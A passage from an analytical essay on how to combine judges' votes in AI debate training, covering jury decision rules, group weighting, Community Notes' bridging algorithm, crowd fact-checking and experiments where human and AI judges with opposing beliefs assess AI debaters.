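Under majority rule, three of five judges can end the discussion as soon as they find they agree. Under a unanimity rule, they must win over the other two or finish without a verdict, so they have some reason to answer objections. Kerr and colleagues cite the jury researchers Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, who distinguish juries that concentrate on exchanging and analysing the evidence from juries whose members mostly defend the verdicts they began with. A unanimity rule might encourage the first kind of discussion, but it might equally encourage the majority to wear down the last dissenter.

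In Waters and Hans's data, jurors who disagreed with the verdict were more likely to have sat on juries that voted early and by secret ballot. Early votes may harden disagreement, or juries that are already divided may vote early to find out where they stand. About three-quarters of the dissenters eventually conceded, and a unanimity rule lets a judge block a decision only if she is willing to hold out.

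Requiring unanimity can also give a judge a reason to vote against her own impression. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) presents a mathematical model in which jurors consider when their votes will matter. A hypothetical panel of five judges votes without conferring and accepts a claim only if all five say yes. Each judge's private impression of the debate is right 70% of the time, true and false claims are equally common, and wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

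A judge whose impression is no might reason that her vote matters only if the other four judges all vote yes, because a no from any of them is enough for the panel to reject the claim. If they vote honestly, four yes impressions and her single no make the claim about 93% likely to be true, so by this reasoning she should vote yes.

If judges whose own impression was no always voted yes anyway, their votes would carry no information and other judges would have no reason to follow them. The model balances when a judge whose impression is no votes yes about 58% of the time. At that rate, four yes votes exactly offset her own impression, so she has no reason to prefer either vote. The table compares the results.

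| Rule and behaviour | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.2% | 17% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 18% | 51% |
| Majority, honest votes | 16% | 84% |

With strategic judges, requiring unanimity lets through slightly more false claims than majority rule does and rejects many more true ones. Under majority rule, these judges have no reason to vote strategically. A judge's vote matters only when the others are split two against two, and then the judge's own impression is the best guide.

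*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory with groups of three and six people who each received a private clue. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their clue indicated innocence, roughly as the model predicts. The groups' overall verdicts matched the model less well than the individual votes did. People can therefore reason this way in a simple game, but jurors may not do so after a long trial.

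The model suits a factual debate better than a moral one. The judge in the example gives up her own impression because she treats her colleagues' votes as evidence about a truth they are all looking for. A judge who thinks the other group has the wrong values learns little from its votes. If she talks to its members before voting, she may also exaggerate her certainty to sway them. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen describes his later interest in how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk, and says unanimity appears to promote discussion less well than some people have thought.

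A unanimous verdict isn't always the most trustworthy either. *When Consensus Acquits*, a theoretical paper, considers courts whose judges may be captured, meaning that they no longer decide on the evidence. Its historical example is the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court whose rules required an acquittal when the judges voted unanimously to convict.

Suppose that shared loyalty makes all five judges say yes in one debate out of ten, whether or not the claim is true, and that in the other debates each judge is independently right 70% of the time. If true and false claims are equally common, a claim that wins by five votes to none is true about 71% of the time. One that wins by four to one is true about 93% of the time, because loyalty would have produced five yes votes. The exact figures depend on these assumed rates, but a developer who gives extra weight to unanimous verdicts may be favouring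 the debates where the judges' identity mattered most.

### Who speaks under each rule

A minority can change the majority's mind only if its members speak and the others listen. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) tested whether the voting rule affects this. The researchers randomly assigned people at two American sites to groups of five, varied the number of women in each group, and told each group to decide either by majority or unanimously, as two of them explain in an essay published by the Social Science Research Council.

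Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke less than the men in their groups, and the others rated them as less influential. The gap disappeared when a group with few women had to be unanimous, and when a group deciding by majority had many women. In both cases, the men could not ignore the women's views, either because they needed every member's consent or because the women had the votes.

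Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, studied interruptions to see how this happened. When there were few women and groups decided by majority rule, the interruptions women received were on balance negative, and these women lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. Under a unanimity rule, or when there were more women, the interruptions were on balance positive.

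The experiment varied both the decision rule and the composition of the groups, which makes it unusually useful for designing a panel. A developer who can't avoid a four-to-one panel may hear more from the fifth judge by requiring unanimity. But men outnumbered under majority rule did not fall silent the way women did, so being outnumbered can't be the whole cause. Women may also have faced lower expectations of their authority. A lone Republican among Democrats may not have that disadvantage and might speak more than anyone else, but speaking more doesn't guarantee a different verdict.

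### Two panels, one proposal

Unlike courts, research funders can give the same grant proposal to two panels of reviewers. The reviewers usually score a proposal separately, then meet and revise their scores. Their first scores often differ widely. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several studies in which a single reviewer's score had a reliability of only about 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, although two other studies found much higher figures.

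Discussion usually brings a panel's scores closer together without changing the result. In some of the studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, only 10% to 13% of proposals crossed the funding line in either direction between the first and final scores. The share that stayed on the same side is close to the 90% of juries that follow their first majority, and it is similarly ambiguous, because many proposals start too far from the line for any reasonable discussion to move them across it.

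Reviewers' scores can move closer together during discussion without becoming more reliable. Suppose three reviewers on one panel score a proposal 2, 4 and 6, and three on another score it 5, 7 and 9. After discussion, the first panel agrees on 4 and the second on 7. The reviewers within each panel now agree, but the panels are still 3 points apart. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European research grants, reports a similar result from studies of larger panels, where discussion reduced disagreement among individual reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable. This was less of a problem for the European grants, because their reviewers mostly agreed before they met.

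*Exploring the potential role of community engagement* describes two American panels that discussed the same four proposals. One consisted only of scientists, and the other also included community members. Both started with the same scores and written comments from earlier reviewers and raised many of the same issues, but they described the strengths and weaknesses differently and reached different scoring decisions on all four proposals. The community members may have caused the difference, but two panels of scientists might also have disagreed, and one panel of each kind isn't enough to tell. A developer could test this by giving the same debate to several panels of each composition and checking whether verdicts differ more between compositions than within them.

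## How can votes be combined so that the larger group does not decide?

If discussion mostly confirms the first majority, a developer who doesn't want the larger group to decide has to change who sits on the panel or how she counts the votes. Suppose again that after a debate 80% of A judges and 30% of B judges vote yes. Suppose also that the panel is large enough to mirror its pool, so the luck of the draw no longer matters. If group A makes up a share *a* of the pool, the share of yes votes is

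0.8*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.5*a*.

A pool with 70% of its judges from group A gives 65% yes votes, and a pool with 30% gives 45%. Under simple majority rule, the claim wins with the first pool and loses with the second. The verdict changes when A's share passes 40%. The law determines who may vote in an election, but a developer's majority may only reflect where she advertised for judges.

### Counting groups instead of judges

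Equal group weighting means averaging the votes within each group and then averaging the two results. If *p*A and *p*B are the shares voting yes in each group, the combined share is

(*p*A + *p*B) / 2 = (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%.

The claim wins whatever the pool, because *a* has dropped out of the formula.

This result requires treating individual judges unequally. On a panel of 95 A judges and 5 B judges, each B vote counts 19 times as much as an A vote. Five people are also a poor sample of a group. The combined share on this panel has a standard error of about 10 points, so a true share of 55% could easily come out below half. With 50 judges from each group, the standard error would be about 4 points.

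The developer must also decide what counts as a group. If she splits B into two groups that each vote 30% yes, the average of the three groups is 47% and the claim loses, even though nobody has changed their vote. Even with two groups, the more united one prevails. Here, A is 30 points above an even split and B is only 20 points below it. A group that tolerates less dissent would therefore have more influence.

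Under a concurrent majority, a verdict stands only if most of each group supports it. A yes verdict requires both *p*A and *p*B to exceed 50%, and a no verdict requires both to be below 50%. The example meets neither condition, so neither pool reaches a verdict. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar principle in Polis, an online consultation tool that sorts participants into clusters by their opinions and promotes statements that have agreement across the clusters.

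A concurrent majority protects the smaller group by giving each group a veto. The developer then has no verdict to train on in the debates where the groups disagree most. If she treats a missing verdict as a rejection of the claim, group B gets its way even when it is a tiny minority.

When disagreement between the groups prevents a verdict, discussion can sometimes produce one. The earlier table gave percentages for six proposals from the Dallas and Pennsylvania polls. Before the discussion, three of them had majority support in only one party. Afterwards, only the visa proposal did. Majorities of both parties agreed on the other five, if everyone who didn't support a proposal is counted as voting no.

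### Scoring by how many minds change

In some public debates, the audience votes for, against or undecided before the debate and again afterwards, and the side that gains more percentage points wins. Open to Debate, which organizes such debates, reports an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winning side among people who have taken a side.

The rule is meant to remove the advantage of starting with more supporters. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 debates from the Intelligence Squared series, found that the side that was more popular at the start would usually have won if only the final vote had counted.

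To apply the rule to groups A and B, the developer needs to know how each group would have voted before the debate. The table shows two possibilities, and in both, the groups end at 80% and 30%.

| Yes votes before the debate | Pool that is 70% A | Pool that is 30% A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of A, 10% of B | 52% → 65%: yes wins | 28% → 45%: yes wins |
| 90% of A, 20% of B | 69% → 65%: no wins | 41% → 45%: yes wins |

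In the top row, both groups moved towards yes, so yes wins with either pool. In the bottom row, A moved towards no and B towards yes, so the larger group's movement decided the result. These verdicts are the opposite of those under simple majority, but they depend on the pool just as much.

A side that starts with a lot of support also has few people left to win over. If 95% of the judges already accept a claim, its defender can gain at most 5 points but lose 95. The opposing side won six of the seven Intelligence Squared debates in which at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start. At the other extreme, *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* points out that a position nobody holds at first cannot lose. A developer who trained AI systems on scores based on changes in support would penalize them for defending claims that the judges already accepted for good reasons.

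One alternative, used in *Winning a Debate*, is to count a side as the winner if it persuades a larger share of both its opponents and the undecided than the other side does. This reversed the official result in six debates. In one, on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the supporters persuaded 44% of their opponents and lost only 26% of their own side. Their share of the audience still fell by a point, because they had started with 57% and their opponents with 25%. But a side that began with at least half the audience nearly always won under this method too, so the larger group still usually decided the result.

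Voters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their first vote. In the top row of the table, support for the claim in the 70% pool rises from 52% to 65%. If 14% of the judges oppose the claim but pretend to support it at first, the recorded figure falls from 66% to 65% and the claim loses. Gene Epstein, who directs the Soho Forum, a New York debate series, writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that one side's online newsletter proposed this tactic before a debate, which that side then won by 2.43 points. Epstein had no evidence that it affected the result, and he thinks such tricks on the two sides tend to cancel out. But he treats any margin below 5 points as a tie, and 14 of the series' first 60 debates had margins that small. A developer could choose not to tell judges how she will use their first vote, though people who judge many debates would probably work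 it out.

### Why more judges may add little

So far the votes have been preferences to balance. When a claim is true or false, they are also evidence, and Condorcet's jury theorem applies. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), independent judges are each right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. With an odd number *n* of judges, the majority is right with probability

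Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The sum covers every *k* above *n*/2, and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. The probability rises towards 1 as the panel grows, because over many independent votes the share of correct ones settles near *p*, which is more than half.

Secret votes and a ban on discussion do not guarantee independence, because judges who never communicate can still make the same mistake for the same reason, such as having all heard a convincing liar. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that adding jurors need not bring a jury close to certainty when all of them rely on one body of evidence. Judges of an AI debate are in this position because they all read the same transcript.

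Suppose the transcript points to the wrong answer in one debate out of five, and each judge votes the way it points 70% of the time. A single judge is right 62% of the time and a panel of nine 74% of the time, but no panel, however large, can do better than 80%. In the misleading debates, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

Group loyalty is another shared cause of error. To measure error correlation, a researcher can record whether each judge was wrong in each debate and calculate the correlation φ for every pair of judges. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey research to convert the average correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges, it is

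*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Suppose judges from group A support the claim their group favours 80% of the time, whether or not it is true, and such claims are true half the time. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.36. Nine of these judges are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above 2.8.

B judges who support the same claims 30% of the time tend to be wrong in different debates from A judges (a correlation of −0.24), so mixing the two groups cancels much of their shared error. But mixing them adds no information about which claims are true. In this example, no judge's vote depends on whether the claim is true, so each judge is right half the time, as is a balanced panel.

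AI judges can share errors even if they avoid human loyalties. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

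Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, and the models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies. Weighting the models by accuracy barely helped. Across four sets of questions, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equally able panel of independent models.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent ones. This estimate is probably too high, because he drew each item's human answers at random from the pooled responses, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. On ambiguous items, some of the models' shared "errors" may also be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. His figures come from language puzzles, so they don't show how closely AI judges' errors would match on moral questions.

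### When one group is more confident

Another way to use votes as evidence is to give more weight to judges who are more likely to be right. If the judges err independently and judge *j* is right with probability *p*ⱼ, the best weight for her vote is

*w*ⱼ = ln(*p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)).

A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2. In practice *p*ⱼ is unknown, so researchers often use each person's reported confidence instead. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes this as the statistically optimal procedure under quite general assumptions. It also found that real groups weigh their members' confidence in much the same way, so a panel that talks before voting may already be roughly weighting its members' opinions by confidence.

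Weighting votes by confidence can distort the result when one group is surer of itself without being more accurate. Suppose A judges say they are 90% sure and B judges say they are 60% sure. Each A vote then counts about 5.4 times as much as a B vote. In the pool that is 30% A, the weighted share of yes votes is 65% instead of 45%, so the claim wins. If B is the confident group instead, the claim loses in the pool that is 70% A, with a weighted share of 45%. In both cases, the difference in confidence has the same effect as swapping the two pools.

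A developer could measure how often each judge is right on debates with known answers and use that figure instead of the judge's own estimate. But a judge's record on factual debates is a doubtful guide to how much her vote on a handgun ban should count.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a rule that can favour people who know they are outnumbered. Each judge votes and also predicts how the others will vote. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than the judges predicted on average. If *v* is the share voting yes and *q*ⱼ is judge *j*'s prediction of that share, yes wins when

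*v* > (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of the group will say yes. Sixty percent wrongly say yes and expect 80% of the group to agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 70% to say yes because the mistake is common. The average prediction is 76% yes and 24% no. "No" wins despite having fewer votes, because its 40% share is larger than predicted.

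*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that votes can identify the right answer only if one also knows how people would have voted if the truth had been different. Voters' predictions about one another are needed because they give some indication of this.

With groups A and B, the result depends on how well the judges know one another. If each judge assumes that everyone resembles her own group, A judges predict 80% yes votes and B judges predict 30%. The average prediction then equals the actual vote in every pool, and the rule produces no winner. If A judges are so sure of themselves that they predict 90%, the average prediction is 72% in the pool that is 70% A and 48% in the pool that is 30% A. Both are above the actual yes vote, so "no" wins in both pools. The rule thus penalizes A for overestimating how many others agree, whereas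 confidence weighting would have given A's votes more weight because its judges were so certain.

Evidence for the rule is mixed. On questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than a simple confidence-weighted vote, according to MIT News. But in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, it predicted sports results correctly 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for majority voting and 55.6% for confidence weighting. Among participants who had shown expertise, though, it was slightly more accurate than both. These results make sense if the rule works by finding knowledge that only some people have, since few people know who will win a match.

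Prelec and colleagues say their rule could also apply to judgments of artistic merit and to legal disputes. On a moral question, though, a judge may expect to be outnumbered because she has noticed something the others missed, or merely because she belongs to a small group whose views everyone knows. The votes and predictions could be the same in both cases.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

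Equal group weighting requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), instead infers people's viewpoints from how they rate notes. Users write short notes correcting or explaining posts that may mislead, and other users rate them. Under its bridging rule, X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta now uses the same kind of algorithm.

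Wojcik and colleagues set out the original method, developed while the system was still called Birdwatch. It starts with a table of raters and notes, in which a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. (A later version adds 0.5 for somewhat helpful.) Most of the table is empty, because each person rates only a few notes. The algorithm leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have made fewer than ten. It then predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

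*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* reflects how favourable ratings are overall. The rater intercept *i*ᵤ is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful. The viewpoint factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale, and their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that the raters' leniency and viewpoints cannot explain.

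The scale has no preset meaning, and the algorithm estimates everyone's position on it from the ratings. It chooses the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. In the original version, the penalty was five times as heavy on the intercepts (0.15) as on the factors (0.03). The algorithm therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high intercept only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

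A note counts as helpful if its intercept is 0.40 or more and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or less. In between, it needs more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) adds that a published note's viewpoint factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5. In the original version, the algorithm next removed raters whose early ratings had matched these provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with authors of too many poor notes, and then repeated the calculation. This removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. Removing them may be sensible when they were careless, but on a moral question it could exclude honest dissenters.

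Suppose groups A and B rate a note instead of voting on a claim, and 80% of A and 30% of B find it helpful. To keep the sums simple, set A's viewpoint factor at 1, B's at −1 and *μ* at 0.5, and ignore differences in leniency. Without penalties, a note intercept of 0.05 and a note factor of 0.25 fit both groups exactly:

- for A, 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.8;
- for B, 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.3.

The sum of *μ* and the note intercept is 0.55, the same as under equal group weighting. With the published penalties, the intercept is about 0.045 if 70% of the raters are in group A and 0.040 if 30% are, so the pool's composition hardly matters. Both figures are far below the 0.40 threshold, so the note stays unpublished. In this simplified case, the two groups' average support would have to be well over 90% for the note to pass.

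X's system uses one viewpoint scale. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second one added little, but their data came from notes on American tweets. If judges of moral questions divide by party on some claims and by religion on others, a single scale may miss one of the divisions, and apparent agreement between opponents may come only from people on the same side of that division. The method also needs to know what each person thinks of many items. A developer could use it with a standing pool of judges who each decide dozens of debates, but not with people who judge only one debate.

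### Accuracy, coverage and manipulation

Twitter switched to the new algorithm on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Under the old rule, according to Wojcik and colleagues, 84% of a note's ratings had to be helpful. They compared the two in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely. Democrats also found the new algorithm's notes more helpful than the alternatives by about 3 percentage points, and Republicans by about 10.

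The researchers all worked at Twitter, and they used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate how well the chosen one works. In a new survey four months later, the reduction was 26%. It may also have been smaller partly because the later survey used a lower minimum score for notes than publication requires.

Agreement across viewpoints is also rare. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025. Nearly 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had reached "helpful" status. Another 4.0% had been classed as unhelpful, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Some of the undecided notes may have had too few raters rather than too much disagreement. Even so, a developer who adopted a similar threshold should expect many debates to end without a verdict.

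Bridging rules make it harder to win by recruiting many like-minded raters, but they can still be manipulated. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, estimate that a coordinated group could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. They say X has since introduced countermeasures. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also concludes that the system is vulnerable, based on simulations in which a minority of raters deliberately mark down helpful notes. A developer who assigns debates to judges has some protection that X lacks, because her judges cannot choose which items to rate.

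### Small balanced crowds against fact-checkers

A developer who knows her judges' politics may not need such a complicated method. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested simple averages of ratings from politically balanced crowds. They hired three professional fact-checkers to research each of 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. They also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated the accuracy of 20 of the articles based on the headline and opening sentence. Half of these raters also saw who had published the article.

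The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, and only 0.56 on political articles. When laypeople were shown the publisher, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66.

Allen and colleagues conclude that a small balanced crowd can match professional fact-checkers, but their comparison slightly favors the crowd. They compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, but compared each fact-checker with only one other, whose ratings are noisier than an average. If a fourth fact-checker had agreed with each of the three as closely as they agreed with one another, her correlation with their average would have been about 0.72, slightly higher than the crowd's.

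Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds. Selecting people who reasoned more carefully or knew more about politics didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26 either, though fewer of them were needed to reach a given level of agreement. Within each party, more reflective people agreed with the fact-checkers more, which suggests that recruiting better reasoners need not widen the gap between groups. Kahan and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the handgun tables.

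Other tests have given mixed results on how far laypeople can replace experts. Wojcik and colleagues cite one in which even well-informed crowds, helped by algorithms, did worse than professional fact-checkers, and another in which a large enough panel of informed laypeople did better than three journalists. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) mentions recent experiments in which even fairly small groups of non-experts were about as accurate as experts.

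Allen and colleagues could balance their crowds easily because the two American parties are about the same size. They warn that where one group is much larger, a plain average could let the majority "certify untruths" about a minority. Giving each group equal weight would reduce that danger. But their experiment compared the crowds with fact-checkers as the standard, and no comparable profession can say whether a moral verdict is right.

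### Many small discussions, then an average

The balanced crowds in that experiment never talked. To get the benefits of discussion without letting one conversation decide the verdict, a developer could divide her judges into several small panels and average the panels' answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tried this with an audience of 5,180 people in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017). Everyone first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

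The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averages of second answers hardly improved for questions the groups had not discussed, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference. Participants in a smaller laboratory repeat of the study said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

Discussion made people's answers more alike within each group but made the groups differ more from one another, so it was better to combine answers from separate groups. The average of five answers given after discussion, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Carro and colleagues cite this line of research to support using panels of only three or four judges in their own AI debates.

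Small discussions don't always have this advantage. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, groups facing a more complex survival problem did no better than a combination of their members' separate answers. Weighting those answers by confidence didn't help either, because confidence poorly predicted who was right.

On a moral question, small panels could increase the larger group's influence. Suppose panels of five are drawn at random and always adopt the verdict that most of their members favour at first. In the pool that is 70% A, 65% of judges favour yes, but 76% of panels would return a yes. In the pool that is 30% A, 45% of judges favour yes, and 41% of panels would return one. The gap between the two pools is 20 points for individual judges and 36 for panels. A developer can prevent this by giving every panel the same mix of A and B judges, whatever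 the make-up of the pool.

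## What have experiments with AI debates found about judges of opposing beliefs?

Most of the evidence on opposed groups comes from settings where people argued the case, but in two experiments AI debaters argued before judges with opposing beliefs. Both experiments used factual claims, so the researchers could check the verdicts, and both asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. In the first, every human judge worked alone. The second also combined judges into panels and compared panels with different majorities.

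### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In other sessions, the judge heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. This setup, called consultancy, is the usual comparison for debate.

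| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Gain from debate | Final advantage of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 6.9 points | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 7.0 points | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 6.9 points | 10.1 points |

The paper's abstract reports that debate brought an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. Those figures come from the last column, so they measure debate's advantage over consultancy. Debate raised both groups about 7 points above their own starting points.

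Debate had a larger advantage among mainstream judges because the lone adviser in consultancy misled them more. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right answer kept it in 39.5% of sessions, while sceptics kept it in 60.9%. Over all sessions, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one 22.9% of the time in consultancy and 8.6% of the time in debate, whereas sceptics switched in much the same way under both. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could easily be due to chance. It shrinks to 2 points if one compares gains instead of final accuracy, because sceptics began their consultancy sessions with a lower score.

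The two groups were almost equally accurate after a debate, but equally accurate judges can still vote differently, so the composition of a panel can affect its verdicts. Suppose mainstream judges are right about 90% of the claims whose true answer suits their views and 50% of the others, while sceptics show the opposite pattern. If both kinds of claim are equally common, each group is right 70% of the time. But on a claim whose true answer suits the mainstream, a panel of three mainstream judges would reach the right verdict 97% of the time and a panel of three sceptics only 50%. Researchers have to compare how the two groups vote on the same claim to find this effect, because average accuracy can hide it.

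Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o imitate each human judge, giving it the same age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, these imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges.

AI judges given personas to imitate human believers and sceptics did not vote much like them. After a debate, an AI judge with a persona agreed with the person it imitated in 66.1% of cases, while GPT-4o with no persona agreed with the same people in 67.9%. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their errors were independent. For sceptics, adding the persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. A panel of these imitations might therefore be accurate, but it is a poor guide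 to how real believers and sceptics would split.

### When a belief favours one answer

Carro and colleagues designed their claims so that a judge's general belief would indicate which answer she was likely to prefer. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. For every topic they also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, for example, will find it hard to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true specific statement and another defended the false one, in three short turns each.

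The 507 human participants each judged one debate or consultancy. Roughly half were informed judges, who held the true general belief about their topic, and the rest were mistaken. The researchers aimed for this balance so that they could see debate both correct wrong answers and spoil right ones. An informed judge's belief always favours the true statement, and a mistaken judge's belief favours the false one. So, unlike in the COVID-19 experiment, a difference in accuracy between the two groups also means that they vote differently.

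Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues repeated the debates with AI judges. These models could already answer most of the questions, so the researchers assigned each one a true or false general belief in its instructions and told it to judge from that perspective. The instructions also allowed it to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The table shows how often single judges chose the true statement before and after a debate.

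| Judge | Informed | Mistaken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 42 → 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 78 → 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 70 → 94 points |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 72 → 68 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% | 93 → 92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 93 → 80 points |

Among human judges, the debate narrowed the gap by more than a third, mostly because mistaken judges, who also had more room to improve, did better. Neither group's change was statistically significant by itself after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. But the groups also moved closer together in the other two human experiments, where people read a debate before joining a discussion.

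The AI figures are less informative about the size of the gap, since a model that follows its instructions faithfully will show a large one. The direction of change is more interesting, because the same debates moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistaken judges towards the truth and GPT-5.2's further from it. A developer who uses AI judges therefore can't assume that a debate will bring opposed judges closer together, even if it does so for people or another model.

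### Three votes instead of one

Carro and colleagues calculated how human panels would have voted, without convening any. They put people who had read the same debate in different experiments into 72 groups of three. By majority vote, 43.1% of the groups would have been right based on the answers their members gave before the debate, and 62.5% based on the answers they gave afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

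These were the highest final accuracies in the human experiments, but much of the improvement came from reading the debate rather than from pooling votes. Individually, the people in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% afterwards. Majority voting magnifies changes near 50%, so it widened this gain of about 10 points to 19. The comparison between individuals and groups is rough because only two-thirds of these people ended up in a group.

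The case for weighting votes by confidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. After the debate, the weighted rule was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45, and its lead before the debate was also two groups. Confident judges were still somewhat more often right. Among people who judged a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. They may have followed the arguments better, since the questions were scientific ones that few people have strong feelings about.

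### What most of the panel believed beforehand

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of panel composition, because it averages over panels with opposite majorities. The paper's appendix reports results for the two kinds of panel separately. Of the 72 human groups, 36 had a majority of informed judges and 36 had a majority of mistaken ones.

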